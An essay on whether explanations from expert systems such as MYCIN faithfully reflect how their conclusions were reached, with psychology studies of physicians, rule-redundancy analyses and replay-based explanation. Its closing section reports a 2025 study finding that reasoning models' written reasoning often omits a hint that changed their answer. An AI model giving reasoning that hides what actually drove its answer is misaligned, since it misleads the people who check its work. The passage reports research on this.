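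Ye and Johnson measured a change in what users believed about the system's conclusions, which is an improvement only if the conclusions are right. They expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions involve judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Prescribing an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive meets all three conditions. In such fields users have little besides the explanation to help them judge a conclusion, so a persuasive justification can do the most good there, and also the most harm if it hides a mistake.

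The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that the presence of justifications was strongly linked to most of the users' perceptions of a system. These included ratings of ease of use, even though justifications did not change how easy the system was to use. Users who like one feature of a program may think better of the rest, so a high rating for a system with good justifications is weak evidence of the quality of its reasoning. The dissertation also found that requiring even a single keystroke to call up an explanation could affect whether people looked at it. MYCIN required much more effort, because users had to enter WHY commands repeatedly.

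Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the field in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and found that the potential benefits of explanations were still poorly understood. They concluded that users will ignore explanations that take too much effort to obtain, and that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and acceptance. A reconstructed explanation could persuade users and gain their trust as easily as a faithful one, and perhaps more easily, because it can use whichever line of argument is most convincing.

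None of this research measured whether an explanation was faithful. An experiment that did would give two groups of users equally clear explanations, one drawn from the program's run and the other constructed afterwards, and include cases in which the program had reached its answer for a bad reason. It would then compare how often each group caught the error. In Ye and Johnson's terms, the better explanation in those cases would be the one that made the advice less acceptable.

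## Whether the rules were the physicians' own reasoning

An explanation could match MYCIN's run exactly and still mislead a physician about whose reasoning it was. Rule 535, for example, treats alcoholism as evidence that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a cause of a patient's meningitis. Because a specialist supplied the rule and the program printed it in medical terms, a reader could easily take it as an example of how specialists think. Scott and colleagues asked only that a program's knowledge and answers be similar to a physician's, and a program could meet that standard while working in a way no physician does.

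### Which parts of a rule came from the expert

In his 1983 analysis, Clancey called the basic connection between a finding and a diagnosis a "psychologically valid association", meaning a link that physicians actually make. He thought a rule's other clauses did not precisely follow an expert's reasoning. On this view, the link between alcoholism and the bacteria in Rule 535 would be part of a specialist's reasoning, but the clauses that control the program's questions would not.

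MYCIN tried every relevant rule in turn, which was even further from how a physician works. According to research Clancey cites, physicians concentrate on particular hypotheses and choose questions that could confirm them. A WHY answer therefore combined a specialist's association with the builders' programming devices, and nothing on the screen distinguished the two.

Clancey based his claim about the core link on studying the rules and working with the physicians who wrote them, not on an experiment. Those physicians often struggled to justify their rules, so he concluded that an expert might know the causal account behind a rule only incompletely, or might have "never even learned" it.

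A physician may instead have learned the reason and forgotten it, know it but not use it, or use it without noticing. Interviews like Clancey's cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but psychologists in the Netherlands designed an experiment to separate some of them.

### Thinking aloud about a patient

In *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (1988), Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin gave participants a medical case on a series of cards, and the participants said what they were thinking as they read. The patient was a 38-year-old man with a history of alcohol abuse and severe pain in the upper abdomen. He had had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, a year earlier.

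The first study had only four participants: students in their second, fourth and fifth years, and a family physician with four years' experience. The second-year and fourth-year students used basic science the most, while the physician hardly mentioned it. He connected the pain with the earlier attack, the possible drinking and the patient's age, and asked himself "how is his pancreas? how is his liver?"

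The researchers wrote down the physician's reasoning as if-then statements. One of them links a house call, abdominal pain, earlier pancreatitis, mental problems and possible drinking to the pancreas or liver. This statement looks like a MYCIN rule, but the researchers chose the format, so the resemblance does not show that the physician had stored his knowledge as a rule.

In the second study, 20 people at the same four levels diagnosed the same case. Afterwards, they explained the disease process that they thought lay behind it. The researchers wanted to know why experts mentioned so little biology while diagnosing, and each possible answer predicted something different about the later explanations:

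| Possible answer | Prediction for the experts' later explanations |
|---|---|
| Their knowledge of biology has faded | Less detailed than those of the more advanced students |
| They still have the knowledge but do not use it | Detailed, but unconnected with what they said while diagnosing |
| Clinical concepts have absorbed it | Detailed, and sharing many concepts with what they said while diagnosing |

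The five experts gave the most detailed explanations, which counts against the idea that their knowledge had faded. The overlap between concepts in the two stages rose from 14.9% among novices to 56.2% among experts. In *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) argued that students first learn biology, then gain practical experience, and eventually combine the two, a process they called encapsulation.

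The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. An expert who has just discussed the pancreas and alcohol may build the later explanation around those concepts because they are still in mind, whether or not biology guided the diagnosis. REX's explanations also shared clues with the expert system's reasoning, yet they did not describe how the system had reached its answer. The study shows that experts could give reasons that fitted their diagnoses, but it doesn't establish that they had used those reasons to reach them.

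Schmidt and Boshuizen's *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (1993) also describes an experiment on endocarditis, an infection of the heart lining. Participants spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes recalling what they knew about the disease, then studied a case for 30 seconds. Students who had the longer recall time remembered more of the case, but internists remembered about the same amount either way. This suggests that the internists did not need to work through the biology to make sense of the patient.

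In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked internists to explain a case of acute bacterial endocarditis. The internists used condensed terms such as sepsis and did not mention bacteria or inflammation, which those terms take for granted. Clancey's "compromised host" similarly stands for a causal pattern without spelling it out. A MYCIN rule without the intermediate steps may therefore have been close to what a physician had in mind in an ordinary case.

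### When physicians go back to causes

Physicians do sometimes include causes in their explanations. Schmidt and Boshuizen cite a study by Patel, Arocha and Groen in which specialists used more causal explanations when they worked outside their own field. Within a field, specialists who did more research and saw fewer patients also used more causal explanations. Schmidt and Boshuizen think that older layers of knowledge remain available and that experts return to them when a case does not fit a familiar pattern. This supports Clancey's view that physicians fall back on causes when a case seems odd.

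The area of medicine also matters. In *Does Applying Biomedical Knowledge Improve Diagnostic Performance When Solving Electrolyte Problems?*, McLaughlin, Novak and colleagues (2010) gave 13 first-year medical students and 19 kidney specialists four cases involving abnormal levels of salts or acid in the blood. Both groups thought aloud and applied an average of 1.8 relevant biomedical concepts per case, but the specialists diagnosed 86.8% of cases correctly and the students 63.5%.

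Applying these concepts was strongly associated with success among the students (odds ratio 4.66). The association was weaker among the specialists (1.72), and its range of uncertainty, 0.94 to 3.11, included 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers had chosen these problems because they expected biomedical knowledge to matter. They also cite a study in which experienced radiologists used more anatomy and knowledge of disease processes than trainees did when reading chest X-rays. The evidence therefore does not support the general claim that experts diagnose without reasoning about causes.

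People in think-aloud studies can report only the reasoning they are aware of, which also limits all these comparisons. An expert who says nothing about bacteria may have used knowledge of them automatically or not at all.

Experiments give better support for the links that Clancey thought physicians really make. In research described by Schmidt and Boshuizen, family physicians saw 32 cases, each with a complaint, a picture of the patient and a chart with details such as age, occupation, past illnesses and drugs. Experienced physicians correctly diagnosed almost 40% of the cases and inexperienced ones 27%. In a second experiment, removing the picture and chart roughly halved the experienced physicians' correct diagnoses and hardly affected the inexperienced physicians'.

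Many of MYCIN's rules for meningitis use the same kind of information, such as alcoholism, crowded housing and steroids. The experiments suggest that experienced physicians rely on such circumstances, so an expert who linked alcoholism with an organism may well have been reporting a connection used in practice. The experiments do not show that the connection takes the form of a rule or has a strength such as 0.3. None of these researchers studied the specialists who wrote MYCIN's rules.

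### The objection that experts do not use rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his brother Stuart rejected the idea that experts store their knowledge as rules at all. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, argue mainly against Edward Feigenbaum, who developed the expert system DENDRAL. Feigenbaum held that experts follow rules of thumb built up through experience, which practice has made automatic, as it does with tying shoes. (This is the sense of "compiled" that Clancey had rejected for most of MYCIN's rules.)

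The Dreyfuses compare Feigenbaum with Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule for recognising piety and received only examples. When Feigenbaum suggested rules to experts, they would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know the rule was not true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". He thought the experts could not fully describe what they knew, while the Dreyfuses thought there might be no hidden rules to describe.

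In their account, people start with rules and leave them behind as they gain skill:

1. A novice driver changes gear at ten miles an hour because the instructor said so.
2. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which is hard to describe in words.
3. A competent driver chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to.
4. A proficient driver sees what matters without choosing a plan, but still has to decide what to do.
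5. An expert sees immediately what to do.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, write that there is "no reason to suppose" that the beginner's rules, or any others, play a part in expert performance. They say experts can recall and follow their old rules, but then perform as haltingly as they once did.

The difficulty Clancey's physicians had in justifying rules does not clearly support this. They accepted their rules but could not say why they were correct, whereas Euthyphro could not state a rule for recognising piety. Their difficulty is also compatible with Feigenbaum's view, since a person can forget why a habit began and still follow it.

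An experiment on skin diseases, which Schmidt and Boshuizen describe, supports the Dreyfuses more directly. First-year medical students learned rules for diagnosing six diseases and practised on slides. Some of the later test slides were ambiguous. Students diagnosed a slide correctly 94% of the time if they had practised on a similar-looking slide of the same disease, but 38% of the time if the similar-looking slide had shown a different disease, even though they had the rules in front of them. Schmidt and Boshuizen report similar results with experts.

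These results show that people may be guided by resemblance even when they have rules to follow. But the results fit another theory at least as well, in which experts remember thousands of cases and compare new ones with them. The Dreyfuses reject that theory too, partly because it does not explain how experts respond almost instantly. They think experience gradually changes the brain in ways that no set of rules can describe, although early lessons still influence the result.

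They concede that the rule-based view is "not provably mistaken". They argue against it on the grounds that experts respond quickly and easily, that rule-based programs do worse than the best experts wherever performance can be checked, and that neural networks can learn without a theory of the subject. These points make unconscious rules less plausible, but none of them comes from studying how specialists diagnose infections. They also inaccurately describe MYCIN as using red and white cell counts and blood sugar to identify diseases of the blood.

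The disagreement is smaller for unfamiliar cases. The Dreyfuses accept that people in an entirely new situation seem to reason from a theory of the subject, much as Patel's specialists did outside their own field.

### What the rules represented

A set of rules can give good advice even if the Dreyfuses are right about experts, and they grant that programs like MYCIN performed impressively in narrow fields. In 1993 Clancey proposed labeling his printout of MYCIN's rules "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The label names the physicians, but "our" also reflects the builders' part in writing the rules.

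The programmers added a good deal to the knowledge they took from the experts. Between 1975 and 1977, for example, the team put considerable effort into devising and testing ways to represent several cultures taken from the same part of the body at different times. Clancey had come to think that the project nevertheless treated knowledge as something to transfer from the expert to the program and then to the user. In this picture, the programmers were like priests who only wrote down "The Word". Clancey later wrote that in formulating new concepts and causal models, the computer scientists had been taking part in medical science.

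MYCIN's knowledge included ideas that no physician had held in that form before the project, such as the order in which the program proposed drug combinations. An explanation could report that order accurately, but it could not reveal a specialist's version of it, because none existed.

A program that behaved more like a physician would not settle whether its rules were the physician's own reasoning either. Clancey notes that the same series of questions from an expert can fit several accounts of the expert's reasoning, depending on what the observer assumes the expert knows. NEOMYCIN could ask its questions in an order that a physician would recognise, and describe its own strategy accurately, even if the physician had followed a different one.

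### Why a rule can be useful without copying the mind

The reply to the Dreyfuses is that people can check and improve a written rule even if no expert thinks that way. In 1984, after much criticism of what MYCIN's rules lacked, Clancey listed among their benefits that writing medical knowledge down explicitly had allowed people to examine and improve it.

In a story that the Dreyfuses tell but call a legend, the US Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It worked well until the researchers tried new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. If the program had contained a rule linking shadows to tanks, anyone reading the rule could have objected before the test. Similarly, a physician could see that Rule 383 did not check the organism's stain.

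This benefit depends on the program using the printed rule, not on specialists thinking that way. Reading a rule can reveal a doubtful assumption, but a rule that looks sensible may still be wrong, and a reader without the relevant knowledge may not notice.

If the physician never knew why a rule was correct, anyone who later justifies it is adding medical knowledge rather than recovering the physician's reasoning. Swartout's group turned to the medical literature when they needed to understand how myxoedema affects digitalis. An explanation with more reasons may therefore be medically better but further from what the person who supplied the rule had in mind.

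The reasons can still help users. Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007) found that learners who understood the causes of a disease's symptoms did better on cases with irrelevant findings or unfamiliar terminology than learners who did not. A week later, they still did better on the cases with unfamiliar terminology. A student may therefore benefit from learning how alcoholism can lead to meningitis even if the specialist who linked them never thought through the steps.

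In 1993, Clancey wanted justifications to record what was wrong with an earlier version of a rule. Writing a justification might mean reconsidering what the program was for, not just adding detail about a single rule.

The note that Davis stored with Rule 383 meets part of this standard because it records the failure that led him to add the rule. A later reader could look up the case and ask whether the rule should apply to patients with a different kind of organism, but would need evidence from other patients to find out whether 0.8 was the right strength.

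## Rule traces under later tests of faithfulness

A rule trace can match MYCIN's record exactly and still list conditions that made no difference to the conclusion. Researchers often check explanations of machine learning models for this fault by removing something the explanation cites and rerunning the model to see whether the output changes. Nobody on the MYCIN project seems to have tested its explanations this way, but the printed rules are simple enough to test by hand, and a 1979 experiment tested the numbers attached to them.

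### Removing a clause from the alcoholic rule

Suppose a 40-year-old alcoholic has bacterial meningitis and the laboratory has found no organism. All five clauses of Rule 535 hold:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

MYCIN therefore records evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The trace prints all five clauses in the same form, as if each were a reason to suspect these bacteria. Whether removing one of them changes anything depends on how the tester removes it:

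| Test | Age clause | Alcoholism clause |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the clause and rerun this patient | No change | No change |
| Keep the rule but change the fact (age 12, or not an alcoholic) | Rule fails | Rule fails |
| Delete the clause and run the rule on many patients | Almost no change | Rule succeeds for every adult who meets the first three clauses |

If a clause already holds for a patient, the rule still succeeds without it, so deleting the clause and rerunning the same patient makes even alcoholism look irrelevant. Deletion can change the certainty, though. If the physician had been only 0.6 certain about the drinking, the rule would have contributed 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for *Diplococcus*, and deleting the clause would have raised this to 0.3. Changing a fact instead, so that its clause fails, makes every clause look essential. Only the comparison across many patients shows that alcoholism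 matters to the conclusion and age hardly does.

Age hardly matters because it is only a screening clause. Without it, MYCIN might ask about a ten-year-old's drinking, but the physician would answer no and the diagnosis would be the same. The trace correctly shows that MYCIN checked the age, but a physician could conclude from it that *Diplococcus* is more likely in adults. In other rules age is evidence, as in the one linking ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*, but the two kinds of clause look alike in print.

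The age clause is not quite redundant, however. Clancey points out that the link between age and alcoholism is not true by definition, and suggests giving it a certainty factor. For a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, Rule 535 fails at the age clause and MYCIN ignores the drinking, so the clause changes the conclusion. By contrast, when a rule asks about surgery before neurosurgery, the surgery clause can never exclude a neurosurgery patient, since neurosurgery is surgery.

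Clancey wanted to move such relationships out of the diagnostic rules and into rules of their own. MYCIN already had some rules of this kind, including one for concluding that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery. A similar rule for age would have left Rule 535 with four clauses. If a physician then asked how MYCIN knew that a teenager was not an alcoholic, the program could have cited the assumption, and the physician could have rejected it.

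The first clause of Rule 535 may be redundant too, since a patient with bacterial meningitis (the third clause) must have meningitis. The second clause affects conclusions, because without it the rule would also apply to patients whose cultures had grown an organism, whom the companion rule already covered.

Clancey's program for explaining the meningitis rules kept only the condition about alcoholism. It selected the finding a physician would want to hear about rather than all the conditions the conclusion depends on. The shortened explanation is easier to learn from, but a reader who took it as complete would apply the rule to the wrong patients.

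A fact can also matter much more for one conclusion than for another. If the same patient is taking steroids, Rule 543 adds 0.4 for *E. coli*, which combines with the 0.2 from Rule 535 to give 0.52. Without the alcoholism, *E. coli* would still have 0.4, but *Diplococcus* would lose its only support from these two rules. The effect on treatment would depend on the other candidates, because MYCIN cut off its final list of organisms at the largest gap between their certainties.

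A physician could have run this test during a consultation. MYCIN reran the case whenever the user changed an answer, so changing "alcoholic" to "no" would have shown whether that answer affected the advice. MYCIN did not run the test itself or include the result in its explanations.

### Rounding the certainty factors

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested whether the exact values of the certainty factors mattered. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they used the ten cases from the formal evaluation of MYCIN's meningitis rules. MYCIN stored certainty factors on a scale of 1,000 steps. Clancey and Cooper rounded the certainty factor in every rule to a coarser scale, combined the rounded values with the usual formula, and compared the results with the originals.

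| Steps in the scale | Values a rule could have | Cases with different organisms | Cases with different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The coarser scales greatly distorted the rules. If Clancey and Cooper rounded to the nearest value, the three-step scale gave *Diplococcus* and *E. coli* equal support in Rule 535, at 0.33 each. The two-step scale raised *Diplococcus* to 0.5 and removed *E. coli* from the rule, along with two of the three organisms in the steroids rule. Even so, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs.

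This stability arose partly because MYCIN's chains of inference were short and the clauses of a rule were often certain, so it did few multiplications. For most attributes, only one rule reached the conclusion, so MYCIN had nothing to combine. The chapter also suggests that the therapy changed less often than the organisms because one drug covers many organisms.

So the difference between 0.3 and 0.35 in a rule would rarely have mattered to a physician asking about a prescription. It could matter more to someone reading the list of suspected organisms, which changed in half the cases on the three-step scale. A trace that printed 0.3 gave the number MYCIN had used, but its precision could lead a reader to think the specialist had made fine distinctions between strengths of evidence, or that the advice depended on them.

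The team concluded that the numbers could vary by about 0.2 without much effect. That is reasonable, but the experiment covered only ten patients, all with the same kind of infection. The four-step scale changed fewer organism lists than the five-step scale, which suggests chance played a part. Clancey and Cooper also changed every number at once, so some errors may have cancelled out. The results do not show what would happen if a specialist had badly misjudged one important rule.

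Clancey had worried about small certainty factors before the experiment. In 1976 Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, was using values as low as 0.05, in steps of 0.05. Clancey wrote to the team that MYCIN was insensitive to changes of up to 0.2 as long as the numbers stayed above 0.2, its threshold for treating something as known. Below that level, several weak rules could add up to a total just above or below the threshold, and a small change could decide whether another rule succeeded. He doubted that anyone had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1.

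Jan Aikins, another member of the team, worried that defining the numbers rigorously would invite disagreement from specialists elsewhere. She thought the numbers should give physicians only a rough sense of how far to trust a rule.

Besides probability and the cost of missing a disease, a certainty factor could also include doubt about the rule itself. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the rule's author was only 20% certain of any connection, so a physician who saw 0.2 in a trace could not tell which was meant.

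The way an author divided up a rule affected the total as well. MYCIN's team encouraged authors to split a rule with alternative conditions into separate rules. If any one of three findings supported a diagnosis at 0.3, and a patient had all three, the separate rules would combine to give

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

A single rule containing the alternatives would have given 0.3. The specialist might have meant either figure, but the trace would show whichever one followed from how the rules were entered.

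### Conditions that a decision does not need

Later work on models learned from data gives the clause-removal test a precise form. One such model, the decision tree, reaches a prediction through a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. People often treat the path of answers as the explanation, as MYCIN's users could treat the clauses of a rule.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a small example, with two yes-or-no conditions, of a path that includes one condition too many. This happens in a tree that predicts "yes" when at least one of conditions A and B holds, and that checks A first. If A is true, the tree predicts "yes", and if not, it checks B. When A is false and B is true, the path is "not A, and B". But B alone is enough, since the tree would also have predicted "yes" if A had been true. "Not A" is on the path only because the tree happened to check A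 first.

These extra conditions are common. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that even in the smallest possible tree, a path can be longer than a sufficient explanation by any amount. They also found extra conditions in trees printed in textbooks and research papers. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. Their algorithms remove these conditions from a tree's explanations in very little time.

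Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, distinguish two ways in which a condition in a rule can be redundant. In *local redundancy*, the rest of the rule already guarantees the condition. If L is the set of conditions in a rule, c is one of them, and B is background knowledge about which cases can occur, then c is locally redundant when

B ∧ (L without c) ⊨ c

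∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right side. One of their example rules requires a salary above zero and an age above 10. Under the background knowledge, people have a salary exactly when they are at least 18, so the age condition is redundant. Rule 535 has the same kind of redundancy if B includes the assumption that every alcoholic is older than 17, because the fifth clause then guarantees the fourth.

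In *global redundancy*, another rule covers the cases that the condition excludes. The example rule also requires that a person's size not be 140. A second rule reaches the same conclusion for anyone of size 140 who has a salary, so dropping the requirement from the first rule changes no predictions.

Siala and colleagues then looked for both kinds in models built by widely used software. They finished checking 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, within the time limit. All 175 had at least one globally redundant condition, and 123 also had locally redundant conditions. On average, a third of a tree's conditions were globally redundant. Software that searches for optimal trees did better, but 135 of its 177 classification trees contained globally redundant conditions.

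Their automatic check would not have found the redundant clause in Rule 535, because the background knowledge in the experiments covered only the values of a single attribute, such as the fact that a length of 17 cannot also be above 30. It contained nothing like the assumption that children are not alcoholics, which MYCIN did not record and someone would have had to supply. Deciding which clauses in a trace mattered therefore requires some of the knowledge that Clancey found missing from the rules.

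Even a rule with no redundant conditions may not fully explain a decision. Siala and colleagues show that a rule's conditions guarantee the prediction if no rule with a different prediction can succeed on the same case. Where rules conflict, the result also depends on how the program settles the conflict. MYCIN had conflicting rules by design, because it collected evidence for and against each conclusion and combined the totals. Showing Rule 535 by itself could explain one contribution to the organism list, but not the whole list.

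The shortest sufficient explanation also leaves out steps the program performed. The tree in the two-condition example checked A, and MYCIN checked the patient's age. Those steps matter to someone tracing a bug, but a physician deciding whether the conclusion applies to a patient would usually be better off with the shorter version.

A prediction may also have more than one shortest explanation. If A and B are both true, either is enough for the tree to predict "yes". Removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removes one condition at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

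### Replaying a decision with facts removed

A program can also run the removal test on itself. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an explanation system for a rule-based program that flew simulated fighter missions. Validating the program's behaviour meant finding out why it had acted as it did. Johnson thought that traces and paraphrases of rules explained this badly, because they included too many implementation details and left out the reasons behind the design.

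During a mission, Debrief stored the situation in which the pilot made each important decision. Afterwards, a user could select a statement in the summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reason. Debrief then worked as follows:

1. It recalled the situation at the moment of the decision.
2. It ran the pilot's own decision-making program on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the simulator, to confirm that the pilot would make the same choice again.
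3. It removed one feature of the situation and ran the program again.
4. If the pilot now chose a different action, Debrief recorded the feature as a reason for the original decision and the new action as an alternative.
5. It repeated this for the other features, and for the parts of any complex feature that had turned out to matter.

Debrief needed seven of these replays to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the unidentified aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered, including that the pilot knew it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft instead. It stored what it learned, so it needed fewer replays to explain a similar decision later.

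Like REX, Debrief built its explanations afterwards, but it did so by rerunning the program that had made the decision. The reasons it gave were therefore features that had changed the program's choice in a test.

Johnson admits that Debrief might not detect the reason for a decision if the pilot made it because something was absent. Programmers could avoid this by storing a value such as "unknown" for missing information. The weakness would have mattered in MYCIN. In the TEIRESIAS session, *Pseudomonas* appeared on the list partly because the program had failed to determine the organism's category, and an explanation that overlooked the missing category would have missed the fault.

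Removing one feature at a time could also miss the reasons for a decision when either of two reasons is sufficient, as in the tree with both A and B true. The test would probably have counted the patient's age as a reason in Rule 535, because the rule fails if the age is unknown. That is correct for this patient's decision, but it does not distinguish a screening clause from medical evidence.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that its explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question Debrief's statements about what the simulated pilot had believed, so Johnson added a way to do that. He gives no figures and no comparison with rule traces, so the trials show that expert users found the explanations useful, but not that the explanations helped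 them catch more mistakes.

### When the explanation is itself generated

MYCIN's interpreter recorded each rule it applied in the history tree, and MYCIN produced its traces from that record. Language models can write out reasoning steps before giving an answer, and these steps may look more like a physician's thinking than anything MYCIN printed. However, a model generates them word by word, in the same way as the answer, rather than reading them from a record. The steps can influence the answer, because the model takes the earlier text as input, but nothing guarantees that they include everything that influenced it.

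Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model changed to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

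This experiment adds something to the input and shows that the models' text left out something that had changed the answer. The test on Rule 535 removes something instead, and it reveals the opposite fault, since the rule's trace includes a condition that hardly ever affects the conclusion. MYCIN's traces had omissions too, such as the 0.2 cut-off, but these were fixed features of its code that a programmer could find by reading it. If a planted fact had changed MYCIN's conclusion through a rule, the history tree would have recorded the rule.

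The two percentages apply to particular models and to questions that the models could answer without writing out every step. A harder problem may require a model to do more of its work in the text, which would make the text more informative. The method also detects only the influences that researchers think to plant. It cannot list everything else that affected an answer, whereas a MYCIN user could at least ask for every rule that had contributed to a conclusion.
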